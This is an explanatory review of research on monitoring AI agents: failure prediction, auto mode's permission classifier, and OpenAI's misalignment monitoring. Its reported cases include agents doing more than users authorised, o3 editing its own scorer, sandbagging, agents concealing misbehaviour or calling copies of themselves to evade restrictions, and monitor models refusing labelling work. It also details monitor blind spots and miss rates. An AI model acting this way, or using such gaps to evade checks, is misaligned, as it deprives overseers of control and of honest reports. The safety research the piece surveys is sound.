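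A monitor can do much better if it is trained on other attempts at the same task whose outcomes are known. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, ran three models 50 times on each task in benchmarks for customer service, function calls and medical diagnosis. They converted every action and response from the environment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each task, they then trained simple classifiers on about 33 runs with known outcomes and tested them on the rest. The best classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain these figures, because each one averages comparisons between runs of the same task.

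However, these classifiers were given complete runs, so they detected failures that had already happened. Gill and colleagues built Precog-RM to predict outcomes during a run. It compares the run so far with a few labelled runs of the same task and makes no prediction when its confidence is low. At a confidence threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early and predicted 84% of their outcomes correctly. For function calls, it stopped 37% of runs early and predicted 90% of their outcomes correctly, but for medical diagnosis its predictions were close to chance. These accuracy figures may overstate the monitor's predictive ability where most runs of a task end the same way.

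Precog-RM needs labelled runs of the same task, which developers have when they train a model by letting it attempt each task many times. In one such experiment, it reduced the computing needed for training by 47%, though the trained model solved 32% of the test tasks instead of 35%. The results of Gill and colleagues show that runs contain far more information than the early monitors detected, but a deployed monitor seldom has the data needed to use it, because a customer's job usually runs only once. The results also cast some doubt on the link with model strength, because the strongest of the three models tested was the most predictable in customer service.

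### Finding the step where a run is lost

Researchers can measure a run's chance of success by replaying the agent from a saved state, instead of guessing it from the text. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from successive steps of its failed runs and counted how often the continuations succeeded. They call the chance of success from each step the *prefix value*. Each continuation had only the steps that remained from the original limit of 100.

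In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded when the agent restarted just before its sixth step. The agent then ran an ordinary file search that led it to the wrong part of the code. Nothing had visibly gone wrong, but none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded.

The agent, using the model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 150 coding tasks eight times each. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. The researchers studied 47 failed runs from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, because these runs could have gone either way. To recreate the exact state at each step, they re-executed the recorded commands and discarded any run whose outputs no longer matched. They first had the agent continue eight times from each of a set of widely spaced steps, then tested the steps in between wherever the success rate dropped sharply. This took an average of 331 continuations per run.

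The *decisive step* is the one with the largest drop in prefix value. It typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In four-fifths of cases, the agent was only reading something at that step. The *point of no return* typically came six steps later. After that point, the researchers could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%.

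This timing may partly explain why monitors do so badly in the opening turns. The agent's runs averaged 61 steps, so the 28% mark falls around step 17. When a monitor makes its prediction at turn five, the agent could often still succeed.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total drop in the chance of success, but in the other 30 the chance fell over several steps. The decisive step is also hard to locate. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The point of no return is more dependable because it requires only that the chance of success stay low.

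Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 labels fell on the decisive step, and two-thirds fell on a step where the chance of success didn't drop. The newest models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A person with a software background made fewer false reports, but five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels showed no drop in the chance of success. Readers tend to notice an early slip that did no harm, or the point where a wrong idea becomes visible, which may be well after the agent adopted it.

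Monitors can stop many successful runs if they learn to treat every step of a failed run as failing. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, trained monitors for web-browsing agents using 2,183 runs. At a risk threshold of 50%, monitors trained this way stopped about 90% of successful runs. The researchers also had a language model mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected in each failed run. Monitors that learned to treat only the steps from that error onward as failing stopped about 28% of successful runs. Part of the improvement comes from lower risk scores overall, since fewer steps count as failing, and a developer could also reduce false stops by raising the threshold.

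When Pan and colleagues allowed the monitors to stop at most 5% of successful runs, the monitors caught about 20% of the failures. A catch counted only if it came at or after the step the language model had marked as the error, so the 20% depends on where the model placed its marks. In 80% of a sample of 150 runs, the model's mark was within one step of a person's, but people may rely on the same visible signs as the model. The test also pooled runs from different tasks, so some catches may reflect task difficulty.

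### Stop the run, or choose the task?

Suppose an agent solves a task in 60% of attempts and has spent a tenth of the usual cost on the current one. Finishing this attempt costs 10% less than making a new one, so starting again is worthwhile only if the current attempt's chance of success has fallen below 54%. Once the agent has spent 80% of the usual cost, that threshold drops to 12%. Early in an attempt, a monitor usually has too little evidence to justify stopping, and by the time it has more, stopping saves less money.

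Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this trade-off using recorded runs of 250 coding tasks, counting how many tasks an agent could solve with a fixed budget of tokens. They added artificial monitors of varying quality that decided at turn five whether to stop each run. Stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 at turn five. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens, probably because the agent was already working mostly on tasks it was likely to solve.

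Choosing the right tasks made a much larger difference. With 2 million tokens, an agent that attempted the fourth collection's 500 tasks in order solved 53 of them. When it started with tasks that another model had solved often and with few tokens, it solved 167. Perfect knowledge of its own success rates would have raised this only to 173. The other model's success rates were useful for choosing tasks because they had a correlation of 0.86 with the agent's across tasks. On SWE-rebench, success rates from weaker models were of little help, and the agent did better by learning from its own attempts. The comparison also assumed that the agent knew each task's average token use, which a developer would have to estimate.

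Even with a within-task AUROC of 0.50, a task-only score can therefore help a developer save tokens and choose which tasks' results an engineer should check. It can also guide safety checks if misbehaviour is concentrated in certain kinds of work. For example, a company whose agents make most of their unauthorised deletions during database migrations can require confirmation for every migration. But if a reviewer has time to check only one migration in ten, the score won't help them choose which one.

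*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that stopping runs can be worthwhile if the monitor waits before intervening. It describes a small monitor for coding agents that raises no alarms during the first 20 steps. When set to stop about 5% of successful runs, the monitor stopped 31% of the failing runs of an agent using Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20% of the tokens. Of the runs it stopped, 76% would have failed anyway.

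A rule based only on the number of steps caught 20% of the failures and saved 11% of the tokens. Task difficulty could explain part of that, because hard tasks take longer and this test also pooled runs from different tasks. In the fourth collection, run length in the first ten turns had a within-task AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. But the monitor did use information from the run, since it caught only 23% of the failures when it didn't have the record of the agent's recent steps.

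Wang and colleagues then tried restarting the stopped runs. At a setting that stopped 68% of failing runs and about 25% of successful ones, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 66.8%. The new successes barely made up for the good runs the monitor had interrupted. When the new attempt could also see and reuse the stopped run's code edits, the share rose to 71.8%, but token use rose 44%. Most of the gain therefore came from keeping the agent's earlier work.

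Better-timed restarts could help much more. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting at the best point on each measured curve would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. This estimate assumes that the monitor never restarts a run that would have succeeded, which no real monitor can guarantee. In 240 real restarts from those points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued. Restarting wherever a language model had marked the first mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

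All these calculations concern wasted computing. A safety monitor can instead pause the agent so that someone can look, and a much less accurate warning can justify a $2 pause. A late warning is also as good as an early one if it comes before the harm. The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 therefore don't apply to safety monitors.

### Is an unethical step coming?

Misbehaviour may also leave different traces from ordinary failure, because an agent that plans to cheat may have to prepare, while one that misunderstands a bug gives little sign of it. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can recognise such preparation before the agent does anything openly wrong.

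The benchmark contains 1,000 paired descriptions of an agent's actions, each 5 to 10 steps long, in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. GPT-5-mini wrote an ethical and an unethical version of each task and gave the unethical one a hidden objective. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes its criteria, adjusts the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit with members of staff. Each step is defensible, but together they prepare the agent to favour applicants with ties to particular staff. The researchers removed telltale phrases such as "frame as", then cut off the unethical version just before its first openly unethical step. A monitor reads the remaining steps and predicts whether such a step will follow.

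Both versions describe the same task, so recognising the task doesn't help tell them apart. In this respect the test resembles a within-task comparison, and good results on it are more informative than a high pooled AUROC.

The main score is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. With equal numbers of ethical and unethical cases, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.67. People scored 0.91 on average. GPT-5-mini had the highest score of any model, 0.85, but it also wrote the cases. The table shows results for some of the other models, and the last column gives the precision each would have if 8% of cases were unethical.

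| Monitor | F1 | Unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.84 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, no written reasoning | 0.80 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B, with written reasoning | 0.59 | 52% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.46 | 62% | 90% |

The researchers considered a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical cases and had a precision of at least 70%. No model they tested met both conditions. Qwen3Guard-8B, a model built to detect unsafe content, scored 0.22, probably because such models are trained on openly harmful text, which these cases don't contain.

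Written reasoning made the Qwen3 models worse at this task. In their reasoning on the cases they missed, the models often accepted a step because it followed a formal procedure, or assessed each step separately and overlooked the pattern. Most models also needed nearly all the preparation. Gemma3-27B's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.26 when it was given only the first 40% of the visible steps.

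The researchers had no base rate for misbehaviour by agents, so they used 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests among real users' messages. Serious misbehaviour is likely to be far rarer. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false-positive rate of roughly 14%, so if 1 in 10,000 runs were heading for an unethical step, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its alerts would be right. GPT-5.4's precision of 100% means it flagged essentially no ethical cases. But by the rule of three, even 1,000 ethical cases without a false alarm couldn't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and with that rate only about 2% of its alerts would be right if 1 in 10,000 runs were heading for an unethical step.

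The human score is less reliable than it looks. People judged only 200 of the cases, and the researchers excluded annotators whose F1 was below 0.3, which raises the average. Agreement between the remaining annotators was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because an honest admissions committee could take the same first steps as a dishonest one. When rating how likely an unethical ending was, people used the whole scale fairly evenly, whereas GPT-5.4 and most other models gave ratings near the extremes.

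In the synthetic cases, GPT-5-mini knew the hidden objective before it wrote the first step, so the early steps contained preparation that a monitor could find. In the researchers' checks, steps in the unethical versions were about twice as closely related to that objective as steps in the ethical versions. A real agent, by contrast, may start honestly and decide to fake a test result only after its fifteenth attempt at a fix has failed. No monitor could find preparation in the steps before that decision, although it might learn that repeated failures make cheating more likely.

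Replaying real agents would be a better test. Researchers could restart an agent from each step of a run that ended badly, count how often it misbehaves again, and check whether a monitor's warnings rise with the measured risk. Rare behaviour would take many continuations to measure, since 300 from a step with a 1% risk would produce only about three cases.

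## How well do monitors catch misbehaviour as it happens?

A monitor can catch an agent's attempt to delete a database by recognising the delete command before it runs. The monitor only has to judge whether the command is dangerous and whether the user wanted it, whereas forecasting from the opening turns requires predicting choices that the agent hasn't made yet.

Results with activation probes are similar. Probes did no better than chance at predicting early on which runs of the same coding task would fail. But Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect *reward hacking* (cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly) as it happens. The two studies involved different failures and models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

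### Actions, reasoning and activations

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or the activations inside the model. Actions are the most reliable evidence, because the agent's description of a deletion doesn't change what was deleted. But whether a command is right or wrong depends on what the user asked for.

Written reasoning can reveal the purpose of an action that looks harmless. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe a programming test in which OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that scored its work. The model wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. Every AI model that Hall and Thompson asked to review the record recognised this as cheating. But reasoning helps a monitor only if the agent writes down what matters. According to OpenAI's own tests, quoted by Gizmodo, GPT-6 Astra's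 reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

Monitoring activations might fill some of that gap. Goodfire's researchers used simple, made-up coding examples to find an activation pattern that accompanies cheating. According to Goodfire, probes for this pattern catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss, and they work on material very different from the examples. They also cost far less to run than having a second language model read everything. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has an interest in this result. The three open models it studied cheated in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three benchmarks. With the same error rates, a much larger share of the probes' alerts would be false in ordinary traffic, where cheating is presumably less common.

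### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off, but then nothing checked the agent's actions. Auto mode lets a language model decide whether to approve actions instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design and the first tests.

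The main target is *overeager* behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches from a remote server. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

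Fixed rules approve most actions. The agent can always read and search files, because this changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. In these tests, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output.

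Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. It removed the tool output because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the researchers restored both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

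The classifier works in two stages. It first decides whether to block, without reasoning, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model rereads the same material and reasons in writing before making the final decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
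| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 100 in every million actions were overeager, the first stage alone would block about 93 of them, along with 85,000 harmless actions. Both stages together would block 83 of them and about 4,000 harmless actions. Adding the second stage would let through ten more overeager actions but avoid 81,000 false blocks, and the share of blocked actions that were overeager would rise from 0.1% to 2%.

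A precision of 2% is tolerable here because a false block does little harm. The agent receives the reason for each block and usually finds another way to do the job. Auto mode hands the decision back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. There are about 48 false blocks for every correct one, so if each costs ten cents in extra computing, the company pays about $5 for each overeager action it stops.

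False blocks are still common in long sessions. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 harmless actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real mistakes probably cluster in fewer sessions, because a classifier that wrongly blocks a command once may block it again when the agent repeats it. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions contain a block of any kind. Independent errors at the 0.4% rate would produce that share if each session had about 26 checked actions. The share may be this low because Gusto's sessions are short, its false blocks cluster, or the classifier has improved since the first tests.

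The miss rate is much less certain than the false-positive rate. A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about 9 misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed could also be harder for the classifier to catch.

### When permission is ambiguous

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It sometimes treated a request such as "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, or treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

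An independent stress test of auto mode in April 2026 used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%. This is compatible with the 17% because the stress test concentrated on the kind of case that the classifier handles worst, while the 52 real actions were a mixture. For instance, if the classifier misses 81% of ambiguous cases and 5% of clear ones, its overall miss rate will be 17% when about one case in six is ambiguous. The fixed rules could add to the difference, because they let an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, so any harmful edit there counts as a miss in a test of the whole system.

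So neither figure is the miss rate of auto mode in general. Auto mode will protect a team less well if its members give vague instructions than if they name the branches they want to delete.

### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with the users it replaces. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts if only 1 in 10,000 were dangerous. To test whether users are paying attention, researchers need to show them prompts already known to be dangerous.

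Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

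| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so a person approving prompts at this speed is a poor backup for it.

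Testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change. Axelsson had looked for evidence on inattention in computer security and found none. This result comes close, although permission prompts aren't quite alarms.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% is weak evidence about ambiguous requests. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers and auto mode refused, which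 matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

The gap is still large enough that routinely clicking through permission prompts is hard to defend as a safeguard, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. But the experiment didn't test an engineer who reads each command carefully because a live database is at stake. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

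Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded them for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag a larger share of harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

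### Is a language model a formula or a clinician?

Meehl and later researchers found that fixed formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, partly because experts are inconsistent. A language-model monitor has some of a formula's advantages. Auto mode's steady block rate suggests that it doesn't tire as clinicians do, but it may be inconsistent in other ways. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate isn't a whole number of misses out of 52. If it is an average over repeated runs, the classifier must have judged at least one action differently between runs.

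The classifier combines facts more like a clinician than a statistical formula. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions, followed by exceptions and then guidance on what the user has authorised. It works through these in order and makes an overall decision instead of adding up fixed weights for each fact. Forensic psychologists use a similar method called structured professional judgment. The classifier's mistakes are concentrated in judgments about consent, where its instructions leave the most discretion. That discretion may cause the mistakes, or consent may be the hardest thing to judge by any method.

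Since the first tests, Anthropic has placed sending code or secrets to an outside destination in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. For these actions, the classifier can no longer misread consent, but a user with a good reason to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier must still decide whether an action belongs in the category.

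Language models can also be swayed by the account they read. Hall and Thompson describe how METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, used AI models to investigate a July 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reviewing. One defence is to remove the agent's explanations, as auto mode does. Another could be to use a checklist and have the monitor check whether particular things happened before it forms an overall impression.

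In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a language model read 150 Claude Code sessions and marked which of 32 kinds of mistake each contained, using a checklist the researchers had drawn up from earlier sessions. The agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to solve its task in 34% of the sessions. One rare kind of mistake strongly predicted failure, but sessions containing one common kind failed at close to the average rate.

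A monitor that counted mistakes would weight both kinds equally, and the more common kind would dominate its scores. Dawes found that equal weights work well, but only after someone has picked factors that matter. Developers can learn which mistakes matter if they know the outcomes of enough sessions. That is fairly easy when the outcome is an unsolved task, as it was in a third of these sessions, and much harder when it is misbehaviour that happens once in 10,000 sessions.

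None of this shows whether a checklist beats an overall verdict. To test that, researchers could have one model judge the same records both ways, fit weights to its checklist answers on half the records, and compare the two methods on the rest. They would need records with true labels from people, and METR has already published a collection.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

MALT contains records of AI agents working on METR's test tasks, with labels from human reviewers. Hall and Thompson used it to test several models as monitors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When set to flag 5% of harmless records, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

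The 5% is a rate per record, so it isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4% per action. If a monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and its errors were independent, about 5% of harmless sessions would have at least one false alarm within about 13 checked actions. A 5% rate per record is therefore a strict standard for a long agent task.

The monitor still produces too many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. With a sensitivity of 80%, about 14% of alerts would be correct if 1 record in 100 contained sandbagging, and fewer than 0.2% if 1 in 10,000 did. The sensitivity may also be lower for sandbagging that arises naturally, because researchers usually created the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing those instructions from the record of its reasoning.

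Monitors can also fail by refusing to label records. Hall and Thompson tried to include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused. Different instructions might have worked, but Hall and Thompson wanted to stay close to METR's original wording. Developers who use a model as a monitor need to count refusals separately, because treating a refusal as "no problem found" would hide failures.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but aren't suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case. Correcting a failure rate for a detector's mistakes differs from acting on its individual flags in the same way. OpenAI uses monitoring both to estimate how common misbehaviour is and to catch individual cases. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as a way to measure a model's behaviour, alongside fixed tests and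 auditors' attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

### Failures that nobody had tested for

A monitor may do well on familiar failures but miss new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. In response, OpenAI built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of trajectories (the full sequence of an agent's steps) before restoring limited access.

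Checking the whole sequence matters because steps that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together, as in the admissions example from *PreAct-Bench*. A monitor that judges one command at a time would probably approve every step.

Outside companies have tested auto mode on attacks that its developers never saw. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

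The improvement on the unseen set suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the attacks it knew about. But both sets came from the same company during a two-week project, so they may be more like each other than like real failures. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

In another outside test, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in the material they read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when Anthropic's latest models had no extra protection, so 720 unprotected attempts would produce less than one success on average. The test therefore can't measure how much protection auto mode adds for these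 models.

### What OpenAI found in its own traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of internal coding traffic from its employees' agents, including everything an agent saw, its reasoning and its actions. The system sent more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. That can be too late to stop a single destructive command, but soon enough to interrupt an agent that works for hours.

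*OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. It produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make an agent misbehave.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read carefully. It is also fewer than 1 in 10,000 trajectories, so even if every alert was wrong, the monitor's false-positive rate at this level must be below 0.01%. This is impressively low for a monitor of whole episodes, but it doesn't show what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, since a monitor that raised no alerts would have a false-positive rate of zero.

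The lack of alerts at the highest level is evidence only about failures the monitor can recognise. If the monitor had covered 10 million independent trajectories and would have caught every severe failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3 severe failures per 10 million trajectories. If it would have caught only 10% of them, the limit would be ten times as high.

The misbehaviour OpenAI found included agents trying to upload files to the public internet and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. OpenAI attributed this mostly to agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and had seen no sabotage or scheming. AI News reports that each type of misbehaviour appeared in less than 1% of traffic, and that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported on their own. Catching those incidents is a fairly easy test, because employees report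 only what they notice.

By October, OpenAI was describing a layered system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Activation probes come first, followed by a language model that reviews the traffic, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a response by people. The aim is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse.

A company can save a lot of money by running cheap checks first and using expensive ones only on suspicious cases. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident cost about $400,000 in computing and covered roughly 1,300 agent records and a large message board the agents had used. That is around $300 per record, so a company couldn't afford to examine millions of ordinary episodes in the same depth.

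Each additional layer can also miss real failures. If four automated layers each pass on 95% of the failures that reach them, people will see only 81% of the failures. An early layer needs to be especially sensitive, because later ones never examine what it discards. Auto mode's first stage, for example, blocks 8.5% of harmless actions to keep its misses low.

OpenAI's monitoring revealed incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR (2026), which reviewed the model, found this aspect of OpenAI's results reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI can detect these tendencies, it would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train models against their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions.

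The argument is reasonable if more dangerous behaviour would be equally visible, but METR notes that the misbehaviour was fairly overt. A monitor that catches many clumsy failures may still miss those of a model that plans more carefully and leaves less evidence. METR's June conclusion is also harder to apply to newer models because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less.

### Monitoring for OpenAI's customers

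OpenAI also provides some monitoring for agents that other companies build on its models through its API, the interface that lets their software use the models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the system checks whether an agent interprets its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and can stop the conversation.

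Auto mode makes an agent wait for a decision before acting, whereas OpenAI's system works *asynchronously*, meaning the agent carries on during the review. This avoids slowing down harmless work, but the agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Suppose the monitor takes a minute to respond. If an agent is deleting 2,000 files at a rate of one every five seconds, the company loses about 12 of them. But if the agent sends a customer database to the wrong address in a single step, the alert arrives too late to prevent the leak.

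Protection also depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI can stop a conversation only if it can recognise that later requests belong to the same conversation.

| Type of request | Monitored | Can OpenAI stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a supported way of linking requests | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without one | Yes | No, but the customer can receive alerts |
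| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The customer then has to find out what happened. An alert identifies the request and may give a general category of concern, but it contains no transcript or full report. OpenAI tells customers to compare the agent's actions with the intended work, and says that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed its instructions. It also advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems. If those approvals become as routine as permission prompts were for the 1,053 testers, they will add little protection, so customers would do better to require them only for the few actions that someone will review carefully.

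## How can anyone tell what a monitor misses?

OpenAI warns customers that its monitor can miss problems. Those misses are much harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers find false alarms by reading the flagged episodes, but hardly anyone reads the unflagged ones, where the missed problems are.

Suppose a company runs a million episodes and its monitor flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm 40 failures, so the monitor's precision is 4%. Its sensitivity also depends on how many of the other 999,000 episodes failed, which nobody has counted.

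| Failures the monitor missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 360 | 10% |
| 960 | 4% |

In every row, the company sees the same 1,000 alerts and the same 40 failures.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) described this kind of difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges' decisions therefore determine which outcomes are recorded, and the released defendants are not a random sample of everyone arrested.

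If a monitor stops an agent from deleting a folder, nobody learns whether the deletion would have destroyed anything important. A company that counted only actual harm would record every successful block as a false alarm. When the monitor lets a harmful action through, people may not trace the harm back to the agent. A customer might notice the missing files months later and blame a colleague.

Researchers in the New York bail study avoided part of the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. A company could similarly use a looser threshold on a random set of low-stakes episodes and see what happens.

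Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. If reviewers read one in ten unflagged database jobs, each failure they find counts as ten. If they read none, this correction can't work because they have no failures to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why such corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. It proposes using experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. For example, if judges nearly always jail a certain kind of defendant, their agreement is treated as evidence of what that defendant would have done if released. That is reasonable when the agreement comes from expertise. Using the same method on a monitor would mean assuming that every kind of episode it never flags is harmless, which is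 the assumption the company needs to check.

### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the unflagged episodes. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% by the rule of three. The million episodes could still contain about 1,000 missed failures, so the monitor's sensitivity could be from about 4% to 100%. Reading the sample would take one reviewer about three months at ten minutes per episode.

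To lower the limit to 10 missed failures, and so show that sensitivity is at least 80%, reviewers would need to read about 300,000 episodes without finding a failure. That would take one person 25 years. A random audit is much better at exposing a very bad monitor. If the monitor had missed 5,000 failures, reviewers would find about 15 in a sample of 3,000 episodes.

A language model can read faster than people, but *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) notes that the cost of using one as a judge rises in proportion to traffic, so in practice most traffic goes unchecked. The auditor, human or model, may also overlook failures. If it recognises only half of the failures it reads, the 3,000 apparently clean episodes are consistent with up to about 2,000 missed failures instead of 1,000.

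### Looking harder at near misses

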